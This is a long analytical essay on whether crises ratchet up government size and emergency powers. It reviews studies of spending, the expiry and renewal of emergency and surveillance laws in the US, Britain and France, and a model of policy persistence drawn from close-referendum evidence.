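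American federal spending since 1800 seems to show four ratchets, after the Civil War, the two world wars and the Depression. Only those after the First World War and the Depression remain clear after adjusting for war-related spending and for the similarity of each year's budget to the last. Both coincide with a large increase in the underlying growth rate of spending early in the twentieth century, so the crises may have caused the faster growth or merely happened as it began.

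In *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long–Run Government Expenditure*, Durevall and Henrekson (2011) tested both the ratchet effect and Wagner's law on Sweden and Britain, using data from the early nineteenth century onward. They found some sign of a ratchet in Britain, mainly after the Second World War, but concluded that it was not a general cause of spending growth. Wagner's law did not hold before 1860, and in recent periods it held only when they allowed for the age of the population.

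### Tests across countries

Comparisons of many countries can include far more crises, though mostly smaller ones. *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2019) covers 69 countries from 1975 to 2015. After a slump in growth, government size and regulation increased more where the left was in power.

They also found "some evidence" that certain crisis policies tend to become permanent, whatever the ideology of later governments. This roughly fits a ratchet, in which the governing party affects how much government expands but has little effect on whether it shrinks again. *And Yet It Grows. Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, an earlier version of the paper, noted that right-wing governments tended not to cut back when they returned to office, and that cuts seemed possible only in long periods of economic growth.

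In a 2016 working paper, Bjørnskov and Rode reported "clear evidence" of ratchets in every policy area they examined. The published wording is much more cautious and is safer to rely on.

The effect may also depend on the kind of crisis. *Crises and Government* (Young and Bologna 2016) used data on 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 to measure changes five and ten years after a crisis. Most effects on the size and scope of government were too small to distinguish from chance. The main exception was that inflation and currency crises led to less regulation over ten years, contrary to Higgs's argument.

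The results of this research have also changed between versions. An earlier working paper by Bologna and Young (2014), also called *Crises and Government*, associated banking crises with smaller government and foreign debt crises with larger government. A later chapter, *Crises and government* (2018), associates currency crises with larger government after five years, and more so after ten. Lighter regulation and higher spending can follow the same crisis, so the later results do not strictly contradict each other. But the estimated effect of any single type of crisis deserves little weight, because the main finding changed from banking to currency crises between versions.

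None of these panels covers a world war or the Depression, the events on which Higgs built his theory. The panels are therefore better evidence about ordinary recessions and financial crises, which do not reliably leave government much larger.

### After COVID-19

The pandemic was the largest shock to American public spending since the Second World War. Federal spending rose by ten percentage points of GDP in one year and fell quickly once the emergency payments stopped. It was still about two points above its 2019 level in the years that followed, at 22.1 per cent of GDP in 2023, 23.0 per cent in 2024 and 22.8 per cent in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

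Population ageing would probably have added some of those two points anyway. If, purely for illustration, spending had been heading for 22 per cent by 2025 without the pandemic, the retained share would be 9 per cent instead of 21. Interest payments have also risen, partly on money the government borrowed during the pandemic. Like the war debts that Peacock and Wiseman had to separate out, this interest is a legacy of the crisis, but it doesn't show that voters now want a larger government.

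Regulation is closer to what Higgs meant by scope. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* reports that COVID-related regulatory restrictions in American states grew by 0.41 per cent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 per cent between 2020 and 2021, with most of the increase in Democratic states. The pandemic was still going on in 2021, so these figures cannot show how much of the increase remained after it.

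### Critics and defenders

Critics of the ratchet explanation most often cite Sweden. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that it stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Many Western governments were also growing long before 1914, and grew again in the 1970s after a calm and prosperous decade.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, had found this convincing until he saw the Swedish budget figures. He wrote on Econlib (2014) that government spending in neutral Sweden rose by 25 percentage points of national product during the Second World War, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen replied in the comments that this weakened Higgs's case further, because Swedish spending returned to its long-run trend after the war. Caplan, looking at the same chart, answered that the trend itself had become steeper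 in the 1930s and that spending only partly retreated after the war.

Higgs joined the discussion to complain that people were criticising a theory they had not read. He had replied to economists more fully in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*. He wrote that they treat his theory as a claim about spending, when the main legacies of a crisis are institutional and ideological. His example was the lawyers and academics who worked for the US government during the Second World War. They went home with contacts and a liking for power, and some of them shaped foreign policy for decades, which would not show up in budget data.

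Higgs is right that spending figures leave out much of what he was describing. But a legacy of attitudes and contacts is hard to measure, so a critic can hardly show that it is absent. Archival tests like the one he proposed for the gold standard would help, because his explanation could fail them. If nobody in the debates of 1933 mentioned the wartime gold controls, that would be evidence against it.

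The economist Warren Samuels raised a deeper objection, arguing that Higgs's explanation depended on an ideological view of law and the economy, which led him to misunderstand the scope of government control and neglect other explanations. Higgs would count the National Labor Relations Act, for example, as an extension of government power over employers. But courts had already been enforcing employers' rights against unions, so one could also describe the act as a change in whose claims the government backed. On that description, it is much less clear that the scope of government grew.

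Some crises lead to liberalisation, which is a problem for a simple version of the theory. Young and Bologna found that regulation fell after inflation and currency crises, and Britain turned to monetarism during the inflation of the 1970s. A plausible reason is that people tend to blame high inflation on the government, so more government looks like a poor remedy. Higgs's own mechanism allows for this, since people could learn from a crisis to trust government less. But the theory then predicts growth only where people draw a lesson that favours government, and someone has to work out in advance which lesson they will draw.

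Recent defenders of the theory have mostly extended it rather than tested it. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk 2025) introduces four papers from a symposium in *The Independent Review*. Hall and Yonk argue that Higgs's framework has advantages over its rivals because it leaves room for other causes of growth and covers both the size and scope of government.

One of the papers, by Yonk and Alec Stamm, applies the theory to relations between the United States and China, where each country's expansion looks like a crisis to the other, so neither has much chance to retreat. Another, by Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March, examines Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, and argues that federal funding of vaccine production continued after the emergency had passed. *Endogenous Ratcheting* (Novak, 2025) looks at how people who gain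 from crisis measures use moral arguments as well as lobbying to keep those measures in place.

Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall apply the theory to nuclear weapons. They trace the growth of the American arsenal to the threat from first Nazi Germany and then a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, and use ideology to explain why the arsenal began to shrink in the mid-1960s. Their explanation may be correct, but if changes in ideology can explain both growth and decline, the theory needs independent evidence of what people believed at the time.

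Most of Higgs's defenders share his politics. *The Independent Review* belongs to the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank where Higgs was a senior fellow. The symposium's two editors are also fellows there, and each co-wrote one of the symposium's four papers. *The Research Program of Robert Higgs*, also sympathetic, comes from a Mercatus Center programme named after the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. Samuels belonged to the institutionalist school of economics, whose members are generally more comfortable with an active state.

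However, the division is not simply between left and right. Cowen and Caplan disagree, though both favour free markets. The Research Institute of Industrial Economics in Stockholm published working papers by Bjørnskov and Rode, who found ratchets, and by Durevall and Henrekson, who found no general ratchet.

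## Which emergency powers and temporary laws outlast the emergency

Higgs cared more about the powers governments keep after a crisis than about what they spend. Powers are often easier to track than budgets because legislators usually write into an emergency law how it should end. Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use only while a declared or recognised emergency lasts. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Both limits are meant to stop temporary measures from becoming permanent, with mixed success.

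### How a power is supposed to end

An emergency power ends when its expiry date passes, the legislature votes to end it, a court rules against it, or the executive gives it up.

An expiry date ends a power if nobody acts, which makes it look like the safest of these, but a legislature can move the date as often as it likes. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) gives the example of Israel, which has been under an official state of emergency since its creation. Each declaration can last no more than a year, but the Knesset can renew it indefinitely by a simple majority.

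If a power continues until the legislature votes to end it, members may never hold the vote, or the executive may be able to veto the result. Courts can rule only once someone brings a case, and cases take time. In December 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a day after the army had announced that it would lift the exclusion. A government that loses in court may also find a substitute. In December 2004 Britain's highest court ruled against the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Three months later Parliament replaced this detention with "control orders", which were milder but also applied to British citizens.

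The executive usually knows most about whether a power is still necessary but has the least reason to give it up. Even an unused power can stay on the books. According to Ackerman, no president formally declared until February 1976 that the order behind the wartime internment had lapsed when the war ended.

### American national emergencies

In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force. President Franklin Roosevelt had declared the oldest during the banking crisis of 1933. Together they kept some 470 special legal powers available to the president. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The act also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, and allowed it to do so by a resolution of both chambers that the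 president could not veto.

Renewal required very little. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), a notice of 3 November, extends by a year the emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The reasons given are that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still implementing the January 1981 agreements, which freed the hostages. Presidents separately renew a second Iran emergency, which dates from 1995.

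Congress ignored the six-month reviews for more than forty years. Its power to end an emergency also became much weaker. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress amended the 1976 act two years later to comply. Since then, ending an emergency against the president's wishes has required a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end President Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed both resolutions and Congress did not override either veto.

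Presidents have declared more than eighty emergencies under the act, and more than forty were still in force in 2025. Most of these are the legal basis for economic sanctions, so ending one would release frozen assets or allow trade with people the government wants to punish. Congress could have written permanent sanctions laws instead, and the word "emergency" is now largely a formality. But a declaration also gives the president more than a hundred other statutory powers, most of them unrelated to sanctions.

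### The USA PATRIOT Act

When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, it set sixteen of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Much of the rest was permanent from the start, including wider powers to demand customer records from banks and telephone companies without a judge's approval.

In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent. It set a new expiry date for the other two and kept renewing them. One of them, Section 215, let the FBI ask a secret court for an order to obtain "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. The National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect records of most telephone calls in the United States. Hardly anyone outside the government knew this until Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed it in June 2013.

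The next expiry date, 1 June 2015, gave critics of the bulk collection programme an opportunity to end it. A federal appeals court had ruled in May that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The provision lapsed for a day before Congress renewed it in a law that ended the bulk collection. Because of the deadline, supporters of the programme needed Congress to pass a bill, when otherwise they would only have had to block reform.

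Section 215 lapsed again on 15 March 2020, as American states began closing schools because of COVID-19. The House of Representatives had passed a renewal, and the Senate approved an amended version in May by 80 votes to 16. Trump then threatened a veto, and House leaders abandoned the bill. Five years later the provision was still expired, although the FBI could still use it for investigations that had begun before the lapse. It stayed expired because the two chambers never agreed on a final text, though they agreed on nearly everything else, and not because anyone had won an argument for abolishing it.

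### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is more important to the intelligence agencies. Congress enacted it in 2008, partly to give a legal basis to surveillance that President George W. Bush had secretly ordered after the 2001 attacks. The agencies use it to obtain the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, without a separate court order for each target. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect messages between Americans and those targets, and the FBI can search these messages without a warrant.

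The 2024 renewal of Section 702 set an expiry date of 20 April 2026, which Congress postponed to 12 June. That week a renewal failed in the House, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*. Some of the reasons had little to do with surveillance. Democratic support for renewal collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked in mortgage regulation, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Section 702 expired for the first time since its enactment.

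The surveillance continued anyway. A court approves the programme for a year at a time and last did so in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that, under a transition rule, orders issued before the repeal "shall continue in effect" until they expire. Companies must still obey these orders and keep their protection from lawsuits. The agencies can therefore go on collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the official end. After that, they would generally have to show a court probable cause for each of 350,000 targets, which is hardly practical. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order that could fill any gap.

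The government has a strong case for renewal. It told reporters that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes, before January, when a Democratic majority that would probably reform the law takes office. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. They want the FBI to have to get a warrant before it searches for Americans' messages. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

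It is too early to count this as a surveillance power that ended. The expiry has shifted bargaining power towards supporters of a warrant requirement, but the transition rule has partly reversed that shift because nobody in Congress has yet had to explain a loss of intelligence.

### Temporary laws in Britain and France

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. It banned the Irish Republican Army, let ministers exclude suspects from Great Britain, and let the police hold people for up to seven days without charge. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers draconian. They would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

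Parliament renewed the powers in Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 through annual votes, and replaced the act with similar ones in 1976, 1984 and 1989. Labour, in opposition, voted against renewal for much of the 1980s and 1990s. In office, it let the power to exclude suspects from all or part of the UK lapse in 1998 and replaced the rest with the Terrorism Act 2000, which covers all kinds of terrorism, has no expiry date and is still in force. By then, the Northern Ireland conflict that had prompted the temporary law was largely over. The permanent act did add a safeguard by requiring a judge, rather than a minister, to approve longer detention.

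France followed a similar path much faster. The government declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, as gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. This let officials order house searches and confine people to their home district without first asking a judge. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande said that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament extended the emergency instead, one of six extensions it approved in total.

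France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could still close places of worship, set up security zones, restrict a suspect's movements and search homes, though a judge now had to approve the searches. Parliament initially set these four powers to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them, and made them permanent in July 2021. Counting only states of emergency would make France look like a success because its emergency ended, but most of the powers remained available in a weaker form.

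### Measures that ended

Many larger intrusions have disappeared. During the Second World War the US government controlled most prices and rationed petrol, meat and sugar. Most rationing stopped in 1945, nearly all price controls had ended by the end of 1946, and sugar rationing ended in 1947. Britain took longer. It introduced bread rationing only after the war and rationed meat until July 1954. It also kept wartime identity cards, which the police came to ask for routinely. In December 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his, and the judges who heard his appeal in 1951 upheld the conviction but criticised the use of a wartime law for ordinary policing. The government scrapped the cards in 1952.

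The COVID-19 restrictions mostly ended within two or three years. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired in March 2022. However, the lockdown rules in England rested mainly on a public health act of 1984, which ministers can still use. In April 2023 President Joe Biden signed a congressional resolution ending the American national emergency over the virus, and the separate public health emergency ended a month later. Hungary is a partial exception, because its government replaced the pandemic emergency in 2022 with one justified by the war in Ukraine and so kept the power to rule by decree.

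Rationing and lockdowns visibly burdened nearly everyone every day, including the families of the legislators who had to renew them. Sanctions, surveillance and terrorism laws mostly affect foreigners, suspects and minorities, and many of the people under surveillance never find out. This probably explains much of the difference in how long these measures last, and it fits Higgs's point that a measure meets less resistance when people do not notice the burden it places on them. Some popular pandemic measures have also lasted. For example, Congress repeatedly extended the rules that let older Americans see a doctor by video.

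This explanation doesn't fit airport security well. Screening inconveniences millions of voters, but the United States didn't stop asking most passengers to take off their shoes until July 2025, more than 23 years after a man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives hidden in his shoes. Fear of blame may matter more here, because officials who relax a rule just before an attack will have to answer for it, but they are unlikely to lose their jobs for keeping a rule too long.

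Nobody has a general count of how many emergency measures expired. The closest thing is the list of American emergencies, about half of which have ended, but it includes sanctions that no president expected to be brief. Anyone making a fair count would also have to decide whether to classify France's 2015 emergency as having ended.

### Comparisons across countries

In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report that nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. They found that in natural disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

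Bjørnskov and Voigt did not expect the result on deaths. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. That may be so, but countries do not choose their constitutions at random. A country with a weak state and a history of coups may write a strong executive into its constitution and also have poor hospitals, in which case the emergency clause would not have caused the deaths.

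In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode while under a declared state of emergency. This increase is relative, so a hypothetical 4 per cent chance of erosion in an ordinary year would become 7 per cent under an emergency. At that rate, most emergencies would still pass without democratic decline.

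The finding also doesn't show that the emergencies caused the decline. Riots, insurgency or an economic collapse can lead to both. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step, and would have found another way without it. Statistical controls can account for some of these other causes, but a leader's intentions are hard to measure. The finding is a good reason to watch a country closely once its government has declared an emergency, but it is weaker evidence of how much safer the country would be if the constitution had not allowed one.

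### Is there a ratchet at all?

Lawyers had their own version of Higgs's argument long before the 2001 attacks. On this view, each emergency reduces constitutional protections, which never fully recover, so executive power rises step by step. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003), the best-known reply, defends American judges' traditional practice of deferring to the executive in wartime against critics who feared lasting damage.

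Posner and Vermeule's main objection to the ratchet theory is that it lacks a mechanism. The economist John Quiggin, writing on the blog Crooked Timber (John Q 2010), describes a ratchet as stable at any moment but fairly easy to move in one direction. Something has to stop it from moving back, and Posner and Vermeule ask what could do that in constitutional politics, where the legislature that granted a power can repeal it. They also doubt that people would agree to emergency powers they knew could never be reduced. A rational legislator who foresaw a ratchet would grant less power or insist on an expiry date.

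Executive power has grown, but Posner and Vermeule attribute this to long-term changes in technology and population. They add that believers in the ratchet overlook trends in the other direction, such as the expansion of individual rights. The record of American wars supports them on this. In 1920 Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, which had made it a crime to abuse the government in print. It apologised in 1988 for the internment of Japanese Americans and paid the survivors. Early in the Cold War, in 1950, it had authorised the detention of people who would "probably" commit espionage or sabotage in an emergency. It repealed that law in 1971 and barred the detention of citizens without an act of Congress, which left citizens better protected than before the scare. Ackerman points out that the ban made it harder for the Bush administration to defend holding citizens as "enemy combatants"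 thirty years later.

Posner and Vermeule also ask whether a ratchet would be bad. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), part of a later exchange, they credit the Civil War with the end of slavery and the Depression with Social Security and labour regulation. People who deny the ratchet can accept that these changes lasted, because they count it as ordinary politics when a measure lasts because most people want to keep it.

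Their demand for a mechanism was reasonable in 2003, but the National Emergencies Act already supplied one. A president can declare an emergency alone, and since 1985 Congress has needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end it against the president's will, so the support of a little over a third of one chamber is enough to keep it. Fear of blame also makes emergency powers harder to end, though it is a less precise mechanism. Neither mechanism applies to every emergency power. The ratchet is therefore a property of particular legal arrangements, and the evidence for a general law of constitutional decline is poor.

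Legislatures may grant less emergency power than a government requests, but what they grant can still outlast the emergency. Vermeule (2008) examined the September 2001 authorisation of military force, the PATRIOT Act and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, and found that legislators gave the executive much less than it wanted each time. Tony Blair's government, for example, asked for 90 days' detention without charge and got 28. *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post about the essay, adds that alarm at an emergency law often leads to a later one that softens it, as the 2006 renewal of the PATRIOT Act did with some new privacy protections. However, although Congress narrowed the 2001 authorisation of force, it set no expiry date, and presidents of both parties relied on it for more than twenty years, partly against groups that did not exist when it passed.

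### Cole's and Ackerman's answers

David Cole, a law professor who later became legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), accepts much of the history of recovery but argues that liberties recovered because people went to court and campaigned. In *Judging the Next Emergency* (2003), he wrote that judges often perform badly during a crisis and better afterwards, when the case reaches them or historians have shown that the danger was exaggerated. Their later rulings then limit what the government can do in the next crisis. In 1918, for example, the government imprisoned people merely for speaking against the war. It did not do so after the 2001 attacks, by which time the law plainly forbade it. If judges had simply deferred to the government, there would have been fewer such rulings to rely on.

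Cole also stressed that governments tend to use emergency measures first against foreigners, who cannot vote, so the majority gets the security while a minority bears most of the burden. If the majority decides when to end the measures, it may be slow to do so, and recovery decades later does little for people who were interned during the war.

Ackerman too accepts that American law has recovered from past panics, but he calls this a "decades-long process". He argues that if large terrorist attacks came every ten years or so, each would produce new repressive laws before the courts had dealt with the last ones. He thought that four or five attacks on the scale of 2001 would devastate civil liberties by 2050. The United States has had no attack on that scale since, so his prediction is untested there, but France between 2015 and 2017 looks more like what he feared.

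Ackerman wanted a government to have strong powers after an attack, mainly to reassure the public and prevent a second strike, under rules that make those powers hard to keep. He called the central rule a "supermajoritarian escalator":

1. The executive can act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature is not in session.
2. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months.
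3. Continuing it for the next two months takes 60 per cent.
4. The two months after that take 70 per cent.
5. Every later renewal, again for two months, takes 80 per cent.

The threshold therefore reaches 80 per cent about six or seven months after the attack. From then on, just over a fifth of the legislature can end the emergency, or 88 members of the 435-seat House of Representatives if everyone votes. Ackerman checked whether there were enough sceptics even after 2001, and found that 115 House members had sided with the ACLU on at least 80 per cent of the civil liberties votes it scored.

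This design partly avoids an objection that Posner and Vermeule make to other constitutional limits. They argue that frightened people will not restrain themselves, and that rules can do little about it. Ackerman's rule lets legislators vote for the emergency at first, while the public is afraid, and gives them a respectable reason to stop later, since they can cite their earlier votes as proof that they take terrorism seriously. Ackerman also expected presidents to use the powers more carefully if they would soon need the opposition's votes.

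The French votes suggest how Ackerman's rule might work. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6, and the one after the Nice attack by 489 to 26, so even an 80 per cent rule would not have stopped either. In May 2016, however, with the chamber nearly empty, members extended the emergency by 46 votes to 20, just under 70 per cent. That vote would have failed under Ackerman's rule, although the government would surely have made more of its members attend. If the emergency had ended that May, the Nice attack would have brought it back in July. Ackerman conceded that his rule would not hold if terrorists kept striking.

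In a 2004 reply to Ackerman, Cole objected that the scheme would let the government detain people without the evidence it normally needs, and that compensating the innocent afterwards, as Ackerman proposed, would not make this right. The rule also covers only declared emergencies, so it would not stop a government from putting the same powers into an ordinary law by a simple majority, as France did in 2017.

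Any such rule works only if the executive obeys it. In later work, Posner and Vermeule argued that law hardly constrains a modern president and only politics does. *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* (Mortenson 2014) replied that presidents regularly comply with legal limits that get in the way of their policies, because Americans care about legality. The Section 702 lapse slightly supports Mortenson's view. The agencies have kept collecting, but under a court order and a transition rule that Congress wrote. Their chiefs are asking Congress for a new law before the order runs out.

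### Do sunset clauses force a real review?

Every renewal of Section 702 has set a new expiry date, and Congress has generally used the renewals to change the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The 2024 renewal wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data into the statute. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. It had begun tightening its rules before Congress acted, quite possibly because it knew a renewal vote was coming.

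A clearer case is Britain's power to hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days, which Parliament granted in 2006 subject to annual renewal. In January 2011 a new coalition government decided not to renew it, and the limit fell back to 14 days, where it has stayed. Because the power expired unless renewed, ministers could end it without finding time for a repeal bill or defending one against the police.

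The annual votes on the older terrorism acts were mostly routine, as were the six-monthly votes on the Coronavirus Act, which the House of Commons renewed by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. In such votes, members can only accept or reject the whole package. Few will reject an entire act because they dislike one part of it, so the government wins easily and learns little. Members have much more reason to read a renewal bill they can amend, but most of that reason disappears if the renewal is attached to a defence bill that must pass.

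Information also matters when a law comes up for renewal. Congress renewed Section 215 several times when most of the public and many members did not know how the NSA was using it. The renewal after Snowden's disclosures was the first to change the programme substantially. In Texas, most state agencies face abolition every twelve years or so unless the legislature renews them. A commission with its own staff first studies each agency and recommends changes, so legislators do not have to rely only on the agency's own account of its work. Texas has closed or merged dozens of agencies this way.

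A sunset clause can also help a measure last. Legislators may accept a temporary power that they would have rejected as a permanent one, and by the time it comes up for renewal, officials have built their work around it and can describe what would be lost. It is hard to know how often this happens, because few legislators say how they would have voted on a permanent version.

Legislators can make a temporary measure permanent when it comes up for renewal. In 2006, after lengthy debate, Congress made fourteen of the PATRIOT Act's expiring provisions permanent.

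## How long an adopted policy makes a difference

How much lasting difference a crisis measure makes depends on how likely later legislatures are to repeal it and how likely they would have been to adopt it if it had failed the first time. Historians can look up repeals, but researchers have to infer what a country would have done if a law had failed by looking at places where a similar proposal did fail.

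### A simple model

Imagine two copies of the same country, one of which has just adopted a policy while the other has just rejected it. A country that has the policy repeals it at a yearly rate h, and a country without it adopts it at a yearly rate g. A repealed policy can come back, also at rate g. If p is the chance that a country has the policy, p changes at the rate g(1 − p) − hp. Subtracting one country's equation from the other's shows that the gap between their chances shrinks at the rate h + g. The gap starts at 1, so:

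- effect after t years = e^(−(h+g)t)
- total effect = 1/(h+g) years

The total adds up the effect over all future years, so it is the policy's counterfactual persistence (persistence times contingency, in MacAskill's framework).

Suppose the annual rate of repeal, h, is 2 per cent and the annual rate of adoption, g, is 3 per cent. After 20 years, the country that adopted the policy has a 75 per cent chance of having it, against 38 per cent for the country that rejected it, so 37 per cent of the original effect remains. Over all future years, the initial adoption adds an average of 20 years with the policy in force. The law would last 50 years on average before its first repeal, so measuring its effect by its survival alone would overstate it by a factor of two and a half.

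Making repeal impossible would raise the total only from 20 years to 33, because the other country would still adopt the policy eventually. If g is 20 per cent because officials were about to adopt the rule anyway, passing it now makes at most five years' difference, even if it is never repealed. Some of Britain's 1912 lifeboat rules may have been such a case, since the Board of Trade was already revising its table when the Titanic sank.

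### Close referendums

The best evidence on real policies comes from a study by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023). He begins with the example of Oregon, which has an income tax, and neighbouring Washington, which doesn't, apparently because of choices made nearly a century ago. To find out whether this was typical, he traced the history of more than 800 state policies that had been put to close referendums in the United States since 1900, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*.

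Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. Policies that pass by a wide margin differ from those that fail by a wide margin, most obviously in popularity. But whether a proposal gets 49.8 or 50.2 per cent of the vote depends largely on accidents, such as the weather or what else is on the ballot. He therefore kept only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. The narrow winners and losers should have been much alike on average before the vote, so he could attribute later differences between them to the result.

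Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force by more than 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and even 100 years. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed. The gap shrank mostly in the first few years and decades, then stopped shrinking.

*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023), a study of 1,640 municipal land conservation referendums held between 1988 and 2012, also found that failed proposals often catch up early. Nearly half the places that narrowly rejected a proposal voted on the subject again within five years, and more than a quarter approved a later one. If a quarter of the remaining failures had passed every five years, almost all would have passed within a century. Freitas-Groff's losing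 policies fell far short of that, which suggests that advocates who are going to try again mostly do so soon. The comparison is rough, because a vote to buy a piece of farmland is not much like a vote on a state's tax system.

Freitas-Groff found few kinds of policy that behaved differently. The results were similar across topics and political leanings, and they hardly varied with a policy's importance, whether he scored that himself or used official forecasts of its effect on the budget. Leaving out obsolete policies made the effect larger, because legislatures often repeal them.

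He also collected data on laws in Congress and on referendums abroad, and used existing data on state legislation. These samples are smaller and cover shorter periods, but they show a similar pattern. But proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and something similar happened with taxes. A bill whose content can be bargained down may therefore have less lasting influence than a referendum, in which voters can only accept or reject the text.

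The 100-year estimate can only use votes from the early twentieth century, and nobody knows whether recent laws will follow the same pattern. The study also counts a policy as in force if some version of it is, so it could miss a looser substitute with similar results. Even so, the effect is much larger than many had expected. Charities that estimate the value of policy campaigns have often assumed that a victory brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks the average gain is probably at least 100 years, though this depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

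### Why the simple model does not fit

With constant rates, an effect that falls to 40 points after 20 years should fall to 16 points after 40 years and about 1 point after 100. Fitting the model to the 100-year result instead makes the predicted effect at 20 years far too large. The table compares these predictions with those of a model with two kinds of policy. In this invented example, 55 per cent of policies stay contested, with h + g at 15 per cent a year. Almost nobody revisits the other 45 per cent, for which h + g is 0.1 per cent a year.

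| Percentage-point effect after | 20 years | 40 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rates, fitted at 20 years | 40 | 16 | 1 |
| Constant rates, fitted at 100 years | 83 | 69 | 40 |
| Two kinds of policy | 47 | 43 | 41 |
| Freitas-Groff's estimates | over 40 | over 40 | over 40 |

A mix of contested and neglected policies would produce the flat pattern. Passing a contested policy would then make about seven years' difference over the first century, and passing a neglected one about 95 years', so the average would describe neither kind well.

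The rates could also fall over time for every policy, which is closer to Freitas-Groff's own explanation. Stanford IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff* summarises it as "time-varying political interest". A policy gets on the ballot when people are unusually interested in it, but interest tends to return to normal afterwards, so few people try to repeal what passed or revive what failed. This lowers both h and g, and is largely why the result of the vote lasts.

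He found some support for this in how much attention different policies attracted. Policies that directly affected more people, or had more news coverage before the election season, persisted less. The difference was moderate, and most of these policies still had long-lasting effects. Washington's income tax shows that an issue can stay in dispute for decades without the outcome changing. Voters there approved an income tax in 1932, but the state's supreme court struck it down a year later. Voters have since rejected the idea ten times in 90 years, according to the Tax Policy Center's *High-Earner And Wealth Taxes Vs. Broad Rate Cuts*. In March 2026 the legislature approved a 9.9 per cent tax on income above $1 million, according to ITEP, a tax research institute.

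### What this means for crisis laws

Freitas-Groff measured coverage before the election season, partly to capture how much people normally cared about a subject. The finding about salience therefore doesn't necessarily mean that crisis laws make less lasting difference than other laws, even though they pass when attention is at its highest. Before the thalidomide scandal, few American voters had thought about how companies test drugs, and few thought about it for long afterwards. A crisis law on such a subject can fade from public attention as other laws do. A law on guns or immigration is more likely to face repeated challenges, whether or not it followed a disaster.

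Repeated disasters raise g, so any one law makes less difference. If Congress had failed to agree on liability after the Exxon Valdez spill, the next large spill would have given it another chance.

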